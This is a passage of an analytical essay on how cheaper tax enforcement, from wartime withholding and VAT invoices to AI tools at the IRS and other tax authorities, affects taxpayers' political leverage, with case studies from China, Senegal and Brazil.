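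The economist Albert Hart proposed withholding to Congress in 1941, mainly as a way to curb inflation, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Legislative History of the Current Tax Payment Act of 1943*. Congress first tried it on a temporary wartime tax of 5% on wages above $624 a year. Extending it to the whole income tax would have made people pay tax on their current wages while they still owed tax on the previous year's. To avoid this, Beardsley Ruml, chairman of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested cancelling a year's tax.

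The public liked Ruml's plan much more than President Roosevelt did. The Treasury calculated that someone who had earned $2,000 would save $140, while anyone who had earned over $1 million would save at least $854,000. The House of Representatives adopted the plan by 199 votes to 188 and reversed itself the same day. The Senate then passed it by 49 to 30. Roosevelt objected that soldiers at the front would later have to bear a burden that the rich had escaped. The final law cancelled 75% of one year's tax, and employers began withholding 20% from most paychecks.

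So taxpayers won a large concession just as they lost the ability to refuse payment. Some of their leverage came from the old system. The Treasury feared mass non-payment, and expected filings fell sharply when people heard that Congress might cancel the tax. But the congressional leaders who opposed Ruml's plan gave way mainly because it was popular with voters, who could still vote against them after withholding began. Congress also kept its power to set the tax rate, so Roosevelt gained a cheaper way to collect taxes but not the power to levy them himself.

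Withholding moved the power to obstruct tax collection from workers to their employers. One employer, Vivien Kellems, refused to withhold her workers' tax and dared the government to prosecute her, but it seized her assets instead. A single firm could not do much, but a government that relies on employers to collect its taxes would struggle to collect them if thousands refused together.

Withholding also made the tax easier to overlook. Workers paid in small instalments out of money they had never received, and Desai argues that this let the federal government grow much larger than it otherwise would have. He thinks going back to one yearly payment would probably increase opposition to the tax. This agrees with the Ugandan experiments, in which people demanded less in return for taxes they did not notice. Nobody knows how much withholding reduced the pressure on American governments, and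 Desai does not estimate it.

### How value added tax creates a paper trail

Value added tax (VAT) extends third-party reporting to trade between firms. Each firm charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases.

Suppose the rate is 10%. A weaver sells cloth to a tailor for 100 and adds 10 in tax. The tailor makes suits and sells them for 250, adding 25. He subtracts the 10 he paid the weaver and sends the government 15. Together the weaver and the tailor have paid 25, or 10% of the final price.

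The tailor needs an invoice to subtract that 10. Buying the cloth off the books would raise his tax bill from 15 to 25, so he will refuse unless the weaver lowers the price enough to make up for it. Each invoice also gives the government a record of what the weaver sold. Kleven and colleagues describe an experiment in Chile in which Dina Pomeranz sent audit threats to randomly chosen firms. The threats had much less effect on transactions that both buyer and seller reported, which suggests that firms were already reporting those more honestly.

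The trail has two weak points. First, people who buy suits to wear can't deduct the tax, so they have no use for an invoice, and the tailor can hide those sales more easily. VoxChina's *Does VAT Have Higher Tax Compliance Than a Turnover Tax?* reports that a Chinese reform improved compliance among firms that sold to other businesses, but had no significant effect on firms that sold to consumers. Second, a firm can forge an invoice for something it never bought. If the tailor claims he bought cloth for 200 rather than 100, he subtracts 20 from his tax instead of 10. An official can catch him only by finding the weaver's copy, and with millions of paper invoices that takes a lot of work.

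### Higher taxes in countries that are now democracies

Kleven and colleagues gathered long-run tax records for 14 rich countries (12 in Western Europe, plus Finland and the United States). In most of them, taxes took less than 10% of national income until about a century ago. The share rose steeply during the twentieth century and levelled off at 35–50%, depending on the country. All the growth came from taxes that rely on information from third parties, such as income tax, payroll tax and VAT. Older taxes on property, inheritance, imports and particular goods stayed flat or declined.

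All 14 are democracies today. Germany, Austria and Italy fell under dictatorship between the world wars, but each restored elections and then taxed much more heavily than before. This pattern would be very hard to explain if representation depended on rulers finding it hard to collect taxes. Cheap enforcement may still have weakened citizens in ways that aren't visible in their constitutions. All 14 countries also became rich and kept good records, so we can't infer from them how often cheap enforcement and democracy occur together worldwide.

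One explanation is that most adults already had the vote. In Britain, Sweden and the United States, mass suffrage came before the mass income tax, although southern American states still kept most Black citizens from voting in 1943. By then, governments needed votes more than they needed willing taxpayers. Some economists go further and argue that giving poorer people the vote helped raise taxes, because they wanted more public spending.

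War is another possible explanation. A government fighting a world war needed soldiers and factory workers as well as money, so citizens could ask for something in return even if they had no way to avoid tax. Besley and Persson argue that wars also led governments to invest in their ability to tax. Most of Britain's increase in taxes came around the two world wars, but taxes rose smoothly in France and in Sweden, which stayed neutral. Kleven and his co-authors conclude that war mostly affected when taxes rose. Their data are about taxes, though, and provide much less evidence on whether war strengthened democracy.

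Voters may also have wanted a larger state. Wagner's law holds that people want to spend a growing share of their income on public services as they get richer. This alone doesn't explain why taxes stayed low through the economic growth of the nineteenth century, but it works better combined with the argument about false books. People may have wanted more public services for a long time, and got them once enough of the economy consisted of firms too big to keep false books.

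If the vote protected people, cheaper tax collection through AI should do limited harm as long as elections keep working. But the twentieth century is a poor guide to a government that no longer needs mass armies if what protected people then was the government's dependence on them in wartime.

### Does it matter whether consent comes before bureaucracy?

Stasavage offers a longer-run explanation. A ruler who already had officials had little need for a council, but where people had long governed through assemblies, the assemblies could take charge of the bureaucracy when it arrived. He writes in his book, as quoted in Diplomacy and Commerce, that such societies can build a bureaucracy "without veering inevitably into autocracy or despotism."

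David Stasavage's main examples are England and China. In the Democracy Paradox interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he says that Parliament was at the forefront when Britain built a tax bureaucracy in the eighteenth century, and that no king was building it to rule without Parliament. In China, the state came first and consent never really followed. Both countries had a commercial revolution in the Middle Ages, but the Song dynasty already had central officials who could tax the new trade in the cities, whereas European rulers had to ask the cities for help.

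If he is right, established democracies should be able to adopt AI enforcement fairly safely, and the danger is in places that adopt it before they have political representation. There are several reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

France also had assemblies before it had a strong bureaucracy, and its kings still ruled for 175 years without calling the Estates-General. Stasavage acknowledges that monarchs on the continent sometimes built bureaucracies to get around their parliaments, but says the English tradition was too strong for this to work. If so, the strength of the assembly matters as well as the order of events. Unless we can measure that strength in advance, we risk calling an assembly strong because it survived.

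It is also hard to say whether a strong state or government by consent came first. English kings were taxing land around the year 1000, well before Parliament existed, which fits Boucoyannis's view that royal strength came first. In China, there is no record of earlier councils, so nobody can tell whether officials displaced an older form of consent or none had existed. A state that builds its bureaucracy first can still become democratic, as South Korea and Taiwan did after building capable bureaucracies under authoritarian rule.

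Stasavage does not think the right sequence guarantees anything. He warns that a legislature can weaken if it lets the executive rule more and more through the bureaucracy, whether the legislature or the bureaucracy came first. His argument holds up best on the point that Britain's Parliament could also direct the growth of the tax service because it already had the power of the purse.

### China's Golden Tax Project

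China introduced VAT nationwide in 1994, and firms soon began to cheat on a large scale. Each month, firms took handwritten invoices to the local tax office, where officials tried to match them by hand with other firms' invoices. Firms could easily change a number or invent a purchase. The government responded with a series of computer systems called the Golden Tax Project, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) study in *Technological Adoption and Taxation*.

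A pilot in 50 cities failed because typists made mistakes entering the invoices into a database, and because firms could still fake purchases from outside those cities. The government gave up on it by the end of 1996.

The second phase, which began in 2001, fixed both problems. A computer produced each invoice, printed an encrypted code on it and sent the code, the value of the sale and the firm's identity to a national database. If a buyer claimed a deduction with a made-up invoice, its code would not be in the database. The government required the system first for the largest transactions and then, from January 2003, for all transactions. Between January and December 2001, the share of invoices that officials flagged as fraudulent fell from 0.22% to 0.02%.

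The reform covered the whole country, which left no unaffected firms for comparison, so Fan and his co-authors estimate its effect on revenue by comparing industries. Chinese firms could deduct tax on materials but not on labour or overheads, so a firm that spent heavily on labour had more reason to invent purchases of materials. After 2001, VAT payments rose most in industries with a high share of costs that firms couldn't deduct. Payments rose because deductions fell, by an estimated 37% for a firm with an average share of such costs, while reported sales didn't rise.

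The estimates imply that the reform accounted for 13.7% of the growth in VAT payments by large manufacturers between 1998 and 2007. Scaled up to all of China's manufacturing, the gain equals about 11.7% of the country's VAT revenue in 2000. This scaling assumes smaller firms responded as the large ones did. However, the calculation treats the least affected industry as unaffected, which makes the estimate too low.

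An earlier version of the research, *Computerizing VAT Invoices in China* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2018), estimated a much larger effect, at 27.1% of VAT revenue over the following five years, and found that the gains shrank over time. The two versions measure slightly different things, but their estimates are far enough apart that the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

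China's total tax revenue rose from 12.6% of national income in 2000 to 16.9% in 2007. The country went from taxing less than other countries at its income level to taxing more, while the number of tax officials stayed about the same. The invoices can explain only part of this increase.

Taxpayers gained no representation, since China had no legislature that could in practice refuse the government's taxes before or after the reform. This counts against the idea that effective taxation is enough to make people demand and win a say. But this was a fairly easy tax for a government to enforce without granting a say, because few shoppers notice VAT and the state owned 38% of the firms in the study in the years before the reform.

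The project has grown beyond VAT, and its third phase, from 2013, covered every kind of tax. A fourth phase began in 2022 with pilots in six parts of the country. It adds firms' social security payments and details of their shareholders and managers, and it shares tax data with the central bank and other bodies, some of them commercial. Fan and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, the government planned to extend this phase nationwide that year.

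Better collection therefore left an elected legislature in charge of taxes in the United States and an unelected government in charge of them in China. The two countries differed in too many ways to prove that their institutions made the difference, but they show that cheap enforcement can coexist with either outcome. The most important thing for citizens is who can already block the government when the new system arrives. In 1943, Congress rejected the president's terms and wrote its own. China's tax authorities can share a firm's records with the central bank, and no independent legislature or court can stop them.

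## What AI changes in tax enforcement

Withholding and coded invoices each made one kind of tax cheaper to collect. The third premise of the worry about AI is that it makes tax enforcement as a whole much cheaper.

Tax authorities can match records and sort cases very cheaply, but they still rely on people for most audits, decisions and disputes, and so far there is little evidence that the total cost of enforcement has fallen much. That could change soon. Most published results concern statistical models that tax authorities designed several years ago, and authorities have only begun to test AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

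### Finding income

Indian tax officials increasingly compare a taxpayer's records with each other instead of checking one return at a time. *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance* (Mondal, 2026) describes how they match income tax returns with sales tax returns, electronic invoices and e-way bills, which record goods on the move. If a wholesaler claims deductions for ten truckloads of cement but the e-way bills show only three deliveries, software can find the mismatch without anyone visiting the warehouse. Other programs search a national database for fake businesses and suspicious chains of deductions. More than 16.5 million taxpayers are registered for the sales tax.

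These systems are in use, but Mondal describes some more ambitious ones, such as a combined financial profile of each taxpayer, only as possibilities. The account relies on officials and tax advisers, and includes no figures for how much extra revenue the matching brings in.

Much of this matching doesn't need AI. *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports that Jeremy Hirschhorn, a senior Australian tax official, told a parliamentary committee that the Australian Taxation Office has used "what would be described as AI for decades" but that its data matching is separate. Some of the savings people attribute to AI had therefore already happened, though for the bargain between rulers and taxpayers, the cost of matching matters more than whether it is called AI.

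### Tax worked out inside everyday software

If employers and banks already report most of someone's income, the state can fill in her tax return. *SARS uses AI to handle 3m taxpayer interactions annually* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the South African Revenue Service has assessed more than six million taxpayers this way, and that nearly 98% accepted the result. The acceptance rate is the service's own figure, and it doesn't prove that the assessments were accurate, because few people will object to an assessment that misses some of their income and some won't notice a missing deduction.

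The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wants to go further. In 2020 it set out a vision called Tax Administration 3.0, in which people would no longer have to work out and report what they owe, because the systems they already use would calculate it. A plumber's invoicing program, for example, could calculate the tax on each job and send it to the government when the customer paid. *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) describes this as a move from voluntary compliance, which takes effort from taxpayers, to automation they would barely notice.

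Such a system would remove several steps of enforcement, since the government would have no returns to check or unpaid bills to collect. It would also make the government depend on software companies, much as withholding makes it depend on employers.

Draft British legislation from July 2026 would give officials more power over this kind of software. They can already inspect computers that hold tax records, although *How to do a compliance check*, a manual from the British tax authority HMRC, says paper copies are usually enough. The UK government's *Draft Finance Bill Measures* would replace "any computer and any associated apparatus or material" with "anything". The government's explanatory note, *Clause 1* (2026), lists web-based systems, software logic, metadata and transaction logs among the things the change is meant to cover. Officers could also require reasonable help from whoever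 developed the software.

Critics say the new wording could let officers inspect people's conversations with AI chatbots. The explanatory note doesn't mention chatbots, but the word "anything" seems broad enough to include a chat in which a trader worked out which sales to declare. But the clause creates no new power to demand information. Officers could inspect the chat only in connection with information that existing law lets them require, and current safeguards, including tribunal approval and any rights of appeal, would still apply.

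A separate clause would let officials demand information from cryptoasset companies, as they already can from banks, without first getting approval from a tribunal or the taxpayer. The same clause would end the annual report to Parliament on how they use the power, though the tax authority says it will keep publishing the data.

### Choosing whom to audit

An audit that finds nothing wastes the official's time and the taxpayer's. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the IRS, found in 2020 that about 55% of the large-business audits it reviewed ended with no change to the tax owed. An older scoring model had ranked those returns for audit.

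TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) gives the clearest figures on what newer models save. IRS employees used to sort individual returns by hand to decide which to examine more closely. The IRS replaced this manual sorting with a machine-learning model and moved 14 of the employees to audits. It estimates that the extra audits could lead to about $26.1 million a year in additional tax assessments. The project's contracts cost $7.9 million over about five years.

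If the estimate is right, the model was a very good investment. But Americans under-report about $542 billion in tax a year, and the gain is about 0.005% of that. The gain also came from having 14 more people do audits, which are expensive. The model freed up that labour by saving work on sorting, which is fairly cheap.

The IRS has also tested a model that picks which of the sorted returns to audit. In the pilot, it brought in more tax per hour of audit but also led to more audits that changed nothing. Suppose ten audits under the old method find $5,000 each in eight cases, for a total of $40,000. A model that targets larger sums might find $20,000 each in four cases. The government gets $80,000, but six people instead of two go through an audit that finds nothing. Those extra audits would matter less to a government that cared only about revenue. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy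 the model.

TIGTA also found that the IRS had no adequate way to show whether its AI models did better than the methods they replaced.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares software and officials more directly. In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and those audits detected 89% less evasion. In the World Bank version of the paper, the figures are 17 points and 47%. The evasion estimates differ widely, but the inspectors clearly did better in both versions.

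This was a simple algorithm working with poor data, so it doesn't show that AI can't choose audits well. But the researchers calculate that machine learning would have increased the evasion detected only moderately. Inspectors may know things about local firms that aren't in any database. Agrawal and Fox similarly expect AI to favour governments with access to more data.

Algorithms did much better at another task in Senegal. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared ways of valuing property for tax in the capital, Dakar, and checked the results against valuations by professional assessors. Relying on algorithms instead of officials' discretion made the valuations more accurate and the tax fairer. Much of the contrast is probably because a house is easy to see, whereas an auditor has to work out what a firm is hiding.

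Türkiye plans to show taxpayers their risk scores before any audit. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye to introduce AI-powered early warning system for taxpayers* describes a platform that will combine more than 150 fixed rules with machine learning and will also warn businesses about risky trading partners. When the plan became public in June 2026, officials expected to launch the platform later that year. The warnings could save a lot of money if people correct their returns without an inspector's involvement. But a dishonest trader could use the score to learn how much he needs to declare to avoid an audit.

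### Building a case and deciding it

On 13 November 2026, IRS official Jim Clifford described a pilot meant to reduce the labour each case requires. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that machine-learning models already flag unusual returns, which the IRS compares with other data to judge the risk of fraud or identity theft. An AI agent would then read what the taxpayer sends in reply, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee for a decision. Clifford gave no deployment date or estimate of the savings.

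If the agent works well, it could cut enforcement costs more than better audit selection would, because each employee could handle many more cases.

Tax authorities generally say that people still make the decisions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that most of the IRS's AI for compliance and fraud produces a score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to act on it. The Australian Taxation Office issued more than 84,000 director penalty notices in one year, which can make directors personally liable for their company's unpaid tax. When asked how it had issued so many, it said it doesn't use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what people owe. That is plausible, because ordinary software can produce notices in bulk by following fixed rules. A tax authority can therefore enforce on a large scale without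 letting AI decide anything.

The value of a human decision depends on what the person sees. Kerry Thornhill gives a hypothetical example in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026). A woman proves her new address with a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer, and the agent summarizes these only as "address documents provided". An employee who reads the summary but not the letter may well decide against her. The IRS hasn't said publicly whether employees will see the original pages. They could decide faster by reading only the summaries, but then much of the judgment would come from the software.

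The IRS has also carried out data checks for its AI uses without consistently documenting them. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration looked at five AI uses and found testing documents for only one, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026).

### Can AI replace tax officials?

The IRS lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (TIGTA, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2025). It hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but headcount has barely changed, and its chief now wants an "AI-first IRS" that gets more out of the remaining staff (Heckman, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, 2026).

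The IRS listed 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, although 61% of the 126 were still in development. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency had hundreds by September 2026. The software is cheap by government standards. GAO cites an estimate of just over $58 million for the two IRS units that spent the most on AI in 2024, though this leaves out some staff and maintenance costs.

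But officials also told GAO that the cuts were limiting the IRS's use of AI. One said the agency might not deploy a model for ranking returns because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Others warned that fewer audits would mean less data for training new models, especially after a change in tax law. The research unit that oversees much of the agency's AI work lost 63 employees who had supported AI.

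For now, AI seems to make tax officials more productive more than it replaces them. A ruler who wants to collect more tax still has to pay officials, who can work slowly, leak information or refuse orders. An AI agent that could carry out a whole audit would change this, and these results don't rule out such an agent.

### Collecting the money and handling disputes

Finding tax evasion doesn't by itself bring in revenue. In October 2026, American officials announced that a surge in enforcement had uncovered $490 million in suspected tax fraud, but it wasn't clear how much they would recover (Heckman, 2026, *Enforcement 'surge' from DOJ, IRS uncovers $490M in suspected tax fraud*).

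South Africa uses AI at this stage to predict which debts it is most likely to recover, so that officials can pursue those first. The revenue service says this contributes to the more than 110 billion rand a year it collects from debtors. It doesn't say how much it would have collected without the predictions, so the figure is weak evidence of how much they help.

The IRS uses automated chat tools to deal with people who owe tax. In June 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) recommended that the IRS develop a way to measure the tools' accuracy (Glover 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

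AI has done least to reduce the cost of disputes. An IRS project analyses past appeals to improve future audits and appeals, but people still argue and decide the cases. Software could in principle take unpaid tax from an account the state can reach as soon as the law allows. But if the taxpayer has spent the money, moved it abroad or persuaded thousands of others not to pay, the state needs courts and bailiffs much as it did before.

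### Why cheap data checks save less than they seem to

*Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models a tax authority that combines full audits with cheaper, partly automated checks. Its main point is that firms change what they report once they know how the authority uses that information.

Each firm in the model reports its profit and some other data, such as its type of spending. The authority uses the data to decide how closely to check the profit. Suppose it audits ordinary firms that report less than 100, but audits research firms only if they report less than 40, because research firms often earn little. If the penalty is twice the evaded tax, the authority needs to audit only half of these low reports. A firm that evades $1 of tax then expects to pay 0.5 × $2 = $1, so it gains nothing by cheating.

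An ordinary firm that earned 150 will report 100, just enough to avoid an audit. But if nobody checks its label, it can call itself a research firm and report 40. The authority therefore has to check the label of firms that claim to do research and report between 40 and 100. More generally, it must be ready to check every report below the highest audit threshold, with either a full audit or a data check.

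Hämäläinen and colleagues estimate what this does to the tax gap, the difference between what firms owe and what they pay, in a numerical example where a data check costs 3% as much as a full audit:

| How the authority uses the data | Tax gap | Change from ignoring the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 0.151 | |
| Uses it, and firms report it honestly | 0.140 | −7% |
| Uses it and checks it, because firms would otherwise lie | 0.148 | −2% |
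| Uses it without checking, and firms lie | 0.186 | +23% |

Firms' incentive to lie removes about two-thirds of the benefit of having the data, even though checks are very cheap. A tax authority that trusts the data without checking it does worse than one that ignores the data.

Even if data checks cost nothing, the authority would achieve only the same 7% gain, because the data only help it decide where to send its auditors, and full audits cost as much as before. This suggests that AI won't lower enforcement costs much until it makes audits cheaper, which is closer to what the IRS pilot is trying to do.

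These numbers come from one example, and the model covers data that firms report about themselves. Data from banks or customers are much harder for firms to manipulate, so India's matching system could do considerably better.

### What the software misses

Matching requires at least two records of the same income, and a cash sale may leave none. Software can estimate that a café is selling more than it declares, but the owner can dispute an estimate more easily than a bank record.

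Income abroad causes a similar problem. The IRS says its estimates of unpaid tax don't fully cover foreign income, digital assets, corporate income tax or businesses that pass their profits on to their owners, because it lacks the data. An account that appears in no tax return is also hard to find with a model that looks for odd patterns in returns. Laws and regulations also restrict how far government agencies can share data with each other, according to Clifford.

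Matches can also be wrong. Nezhad Nisi and colleagues point out that the designers of such a system have to choose between missing more cheats and accusing more honest people. Suppose 2% of 10 million taxpayers cheat, and a model flags 90% of the cheats but only 1% of everyone else. It flags 180,000 cheats and 98,000 honest people, so about 35% of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. A government can pay officials to tell the two groups apart, or it can send everyone flagged a demand and leave the honest people to prove their innocence. The second choice mostly moves the work to taxpayers, even though it looks like a fall in enforcement cost.

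Some taxpayers avoid tax without hiding anything. A company may disclose every transaction and argue that the law allows its deductions, and better information about its income won't settle that argument.

AI could help taxpayers find such arguments too. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tested whether language models could understand and invent schemes for reducing tax. None of the models consistently produced schemes that would work, but OpenAI's o1-preview came up with a new one. That model dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so I expect them to do much better. Governments could use the same ability to find loopholes, but they may have to pass a law to close each one, and a taxpayer needs only one scheme that works. AI also makes long replies and appeals easier to write. If many taxpayers send them, the IRS's agent may save less time than the agency hopes.

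### Whose income becomes visible first?

Wage earners have already lost privacy, since their employers report their pay. Small traders and self-employed people will probably lose it next, because card payments, online platforms and electronic invoices now record more of what they sell. India's matching system covers them, and Türkiye's platform will be used to look for undeclared business activity.

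The income of the wealthy is harder to track, partly because many rich Americans earn money through partnerships, whose profits pass to the partners before anyone pays income tax on them. A large partnership may have thousands of partners, some of which are partnerships themselves, and the IRS struggles to trace money through the layers. It built a model to find the riskiest returns from large partnerships. By April 2024 it had used the model to select 82 returns from 2021 for audit, but no results were available when TIGTA reported a year later.

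The IRS had planned to increase its audit rate for large partnerships from 0.1% to 1% by the 2026 tax year, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration thought budget cuts made this unlikely. Congress had given the IRS about $79.4 billion in extra funding in 2022, and later laws reduced the amount it could spend to about $25.9 billion. Who becomes visible to the tax authority therefore depends on politics as well as technology. Budget cuts tend to protect partnerships, because auditing one can take skilled staff several years, while checking a trader's invoices takes little staff time.

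AI doesn't always favour the rich. In Dakar, the algorithms improved vertical equity, meaning that owners of more valuable property paid appropriately more. Property is a special case because it can't be moved abroad or split between layers of companies. But AI may also become good at tracing money through partnerships, since much of that work is reading and connecting large numbers of documents.

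If small traders become visible first, they lose leverage while the wealthy keep theirs. Suppose each group earns half of the income in the earlier illustration, so the ruler demands 15 from each. When both groups hide 40% of their income, the ruler can collect 9 from each by force. If AI cuts the share that traders can hide to 10% but doesn't affect the wealthy, the ruler can force 13.5 from the traders but still only 9 from the wealthy. Leaving aside enforcement costs, the ruler can still gain 6 by persuading the wealthy to pay willingly, but only 1.5 by persuading the traders.

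The wealthy would then have less reason to join the traders in asking for a general say over taxes, because they could negotiate for themselves, as French elites did.

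## Which leverage remains when income cannot be hidden

Hiding income is an unusual form of leverage because the person who uses it gains money. A café owner who leaves cash sales off the books keeps the tax, and she can do it alone. Other ways of putting pressure on a ruler usually require sacrifice. Strikers lose wages, emigrants leave their families behind, and protesters risk arrest. Most of these methods also work only if many people act together. So even if citizens keep every other source of leverage, cheap enforcement takes away the one that is easiest to use.

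The fourth premise of the worry about AI is that nothing makes up for taxpayers losing the ability to hide income. This premise needs to be tested separately for each of their other sources of leverage, because AI affects them differently and much of the potential damage to them would come from AI used outside the tax office.

| Source of leverage | What the ruler could lose | Effect of cheap tax enforcement | Effect of other uses of AI |
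| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting | Office | None directly | Weaker if the government can use AI to harass opponents |
| Protest | Order, and perhaps office | Small, unless the state punishes protesters through their taxes | Weaker where police can identify people in a crowd |
| Leaving or moving assets | Part of the tax base | Weaker if the state can follow the assets | Stronger for owners who can use AI to conceal them |
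| Working and investing less | Part of the tax base | Stronger, because each unit of lost income costs more tax | Weaker if machines can do the work |
| Officials' refusal | The ability to carry out policy | Weaker as software does more of the work | Weaker still if the police and army also need fewer people |

### The earlier example when taxpayers produce less

In the invented example, a ruler demands 30 from taxpayers who earn 100, and cheap monitoring raises the smallest grant he would accept from 17 to 30. That example kept income at 100 whether or not the two sides agreed. Suppose instead that taxpayers who have not consented produce only 70, because some of them close businesses, turn down overtime or move away.

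The ruler still charges 30%, and under cheap monitoring people can hide only a tenth of what they earn. With income down to 70, he collects 0.3 × 0.9 × 70 = 18.9 by force. After spending 2 on enforcement, he nets 16.9, compared with 25 when income stayed at 100. The smallest grant he will accept therefore falls from 30 to 16.9 + 1 + 4 = 21.9.

| | Costly monitoring | Cheap monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
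| Ruler's net income from force if taxpayers still earn 100 | 12 | 25 |
| Ruler's net income from force if they earn 70 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Largest concessions he would make for a willing payment of 30, if they would otherwise earn 100 | 17 | 4 |
| Largest concessions he would make for a willing payment of 30, if they would otherwise earn 70 | 22.4 | 12.1 |

Cheap monitoring leaves taxpayers who can cut production worse off, since the most they could win falls from 22.4 to 12.1. But they keep a little over half of their leverage, while taxpayers who could only hide income keep less than a quarter.

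The threat to produce less becomes more powerful when income is visible. A fall of 30 in production costs the ruler 5.4 in tax if people hide 40% of their income, but 8.1 if they hide only 10%, because he would have taxed more of the lost income.

But carrying out this threat costs taxpayers more than it costs the ruler. Under cheap monitoring, taxpayers who earn 100 and pay 27 keep 73. If they earn 70 and pay 18.9, they keep 51.1. They lose about 22 to deprive the ruler of about 8, and gain only some free time. A ruler might reasonably doubt that they would keep this up for long. The example also assumes that the ruler needs their work, which AI could change.

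### Leaving and moving assets

An investor who moves money abroad can still earn a return on it, so her threat to do so is easier to believe than a striker's. Bates and Lien's account implies that a nurse with a local licence, a mortgage and children at school has much less leverage.

Better monitoring weakens the investor's threat only if the government can also stop or tax the transfer, which usually requires help from the country where the money ends up. Owners can also use AI to make their assets harder to follow. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect a "legibility arms race" between governments that use AI to see what people are doing and people who use it to stay hidden, for example through intricate financial structures or false identities. The volume of transactions by AI agents could also make the economy harder to monitor. They point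 out that electronic payments have already made visible a lot of trade that used to happen in cash, while cryptocurrencies have created new ways to launder money.

If they are right, some income will stay hidden however good tax software becomes. But the best concealment will probably cost money, and a small trader whose customers pay by phone has few ways to hide income. The arms race between concealment and enforcement is therefore more likely to preserve the leverage of the rich than that of people who have few other sources of leverage.

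### Votes, and Brazil's retreat over instant payments

Voters can threaten a ruler's job however much he knows about their incomes. American workers kept their votes when withholding took away their ability to refuse income tax. This leverage requires votes to stay secret, and tax software doesn't directly reveal how anyone voted.

Brazil's elected government recently gave way over monitoring payments. On 1 January 2025 it began requiring payment apps and other financial technology firms (fintechs) to report customers' transactions to the tax authority, as banks already did. The rule covered money sent through Pix, an instant payment system that Brazilians use tens of millions of times a day, according to eNCA's *In Brazil, disinformation deals Lula a bruising defeat*.

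The rule was milder than many people believed. Receita Federal (2025), the tax authority, explained in a public Q&A that it would receive only totals, not details of individual Pix payments. It had also raised the threshold above which firms had to report, from 2,000 to 5,000 reais for individuals and from 6,000 to 15,000 for companies. For people who used only an ordinary bank, this meant less reporting than before.

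Even so, a rumour spread that the government was going to tax Pix. An opposition congressman, Nikolas Ferreira, made a video that got more than 300 million views. He admitted that the rule didn't tax Pix, but said that the government would monitor workers as if they were major tax evaders. In a poll that eNCA cites, 87% of people had heard the rumour, and 67% of those believed it. Congresso em Foco (2025) reported that Pix payments fell by 10.9% in the week from 4 to 10 January. The central bank denied that the rumour was the cause, and people tend to spend less after Christmas.

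The government withdrew the rule on 15 January and the next day issued a provisional measure that reinforced the secrecy of Pix payments and confirmed that it would not tax them. Senado Federal's *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória* (2025) adds that the measure made it an abusive practice for shops to charge customers extra for using Pix.

The government abandoned third-party reporting within about two weeks, although most objectors could not have stopped a payment firm from reporting them. Public opinion was probably the main reason, but the opposition also had a legal route. An economist quoted by Brasil de Fato pointed out that if the rule had stayed, a member of Congress could have proposed a decree to annul it. People could also have gone back to cash, which would have made their income less visible than before, but only while shops still accepted it.

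The episode is less encouraging as an example of citizens defending their interests. Many of them were angry about a tax that didn't exist, and the retreat also protected people who used payment apps to evade tax or launder money. The retreat didn't last long either. In late August, police broke up a huge fraud and money-laundering scheme linked to the Primeiro Comando da Capital, a criminal gang. The tax authority published a new rule a day later, as Correio Braziliense's *Receita Federal enquadra fintechs* (2025) reports. Receita Federal's *Instrução Normativa nº 2.278, de 28 de agosto de 2025* (2025) put payment firms under the same reporting duties as banks, this time as a measure against crime. bne IntelliNews' *Brazil to require fintechs to report customer data* (2025) quotes the authority's argument that criminals had been exploiting a regulatory gap. The rumour of a tax returned too,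 and Itabira Online republished a statement dismissing it as a lie that served organised crime.

Whether public pressure succeeded therefore depended heavily on how the government presented the rule. The rule was hard to defend as a way to catch ordinary evaders and much easier as a way to catch gangsters, though it collected similar information in both cases.

Brazil's Congress also resisted the government over an actual tax. In June 2025 both chambers overturned a presidential decree that raised a tax on financial transactions (Ayres, *Brazil Congress nixes Lula's financial transactions tax hike*), which EY (2025) calls a rare step. The vote did not settle the matter, because the government then asked the Supreme Court to declare its decrees constitutional. The leverage here came from a legislature that could overturn the decree and a court that both sides had to take seriously, not from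 anyone's ability to hide income.

Kenya's parliament passed a finance bill with a range of tax increases in June 2024. Protesters broke into the building the same day, and President William Ruto refused to sign the bill a day later. Protest stopped taxes that elected representatives had approved, but police shot some of the protesters dead. The case offers little evidence about monitoring, because the protesters mostly objected to higher taxes and the cost of living, not to the government's knowledge of their incomes.

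### Protest when police can identify the crowd

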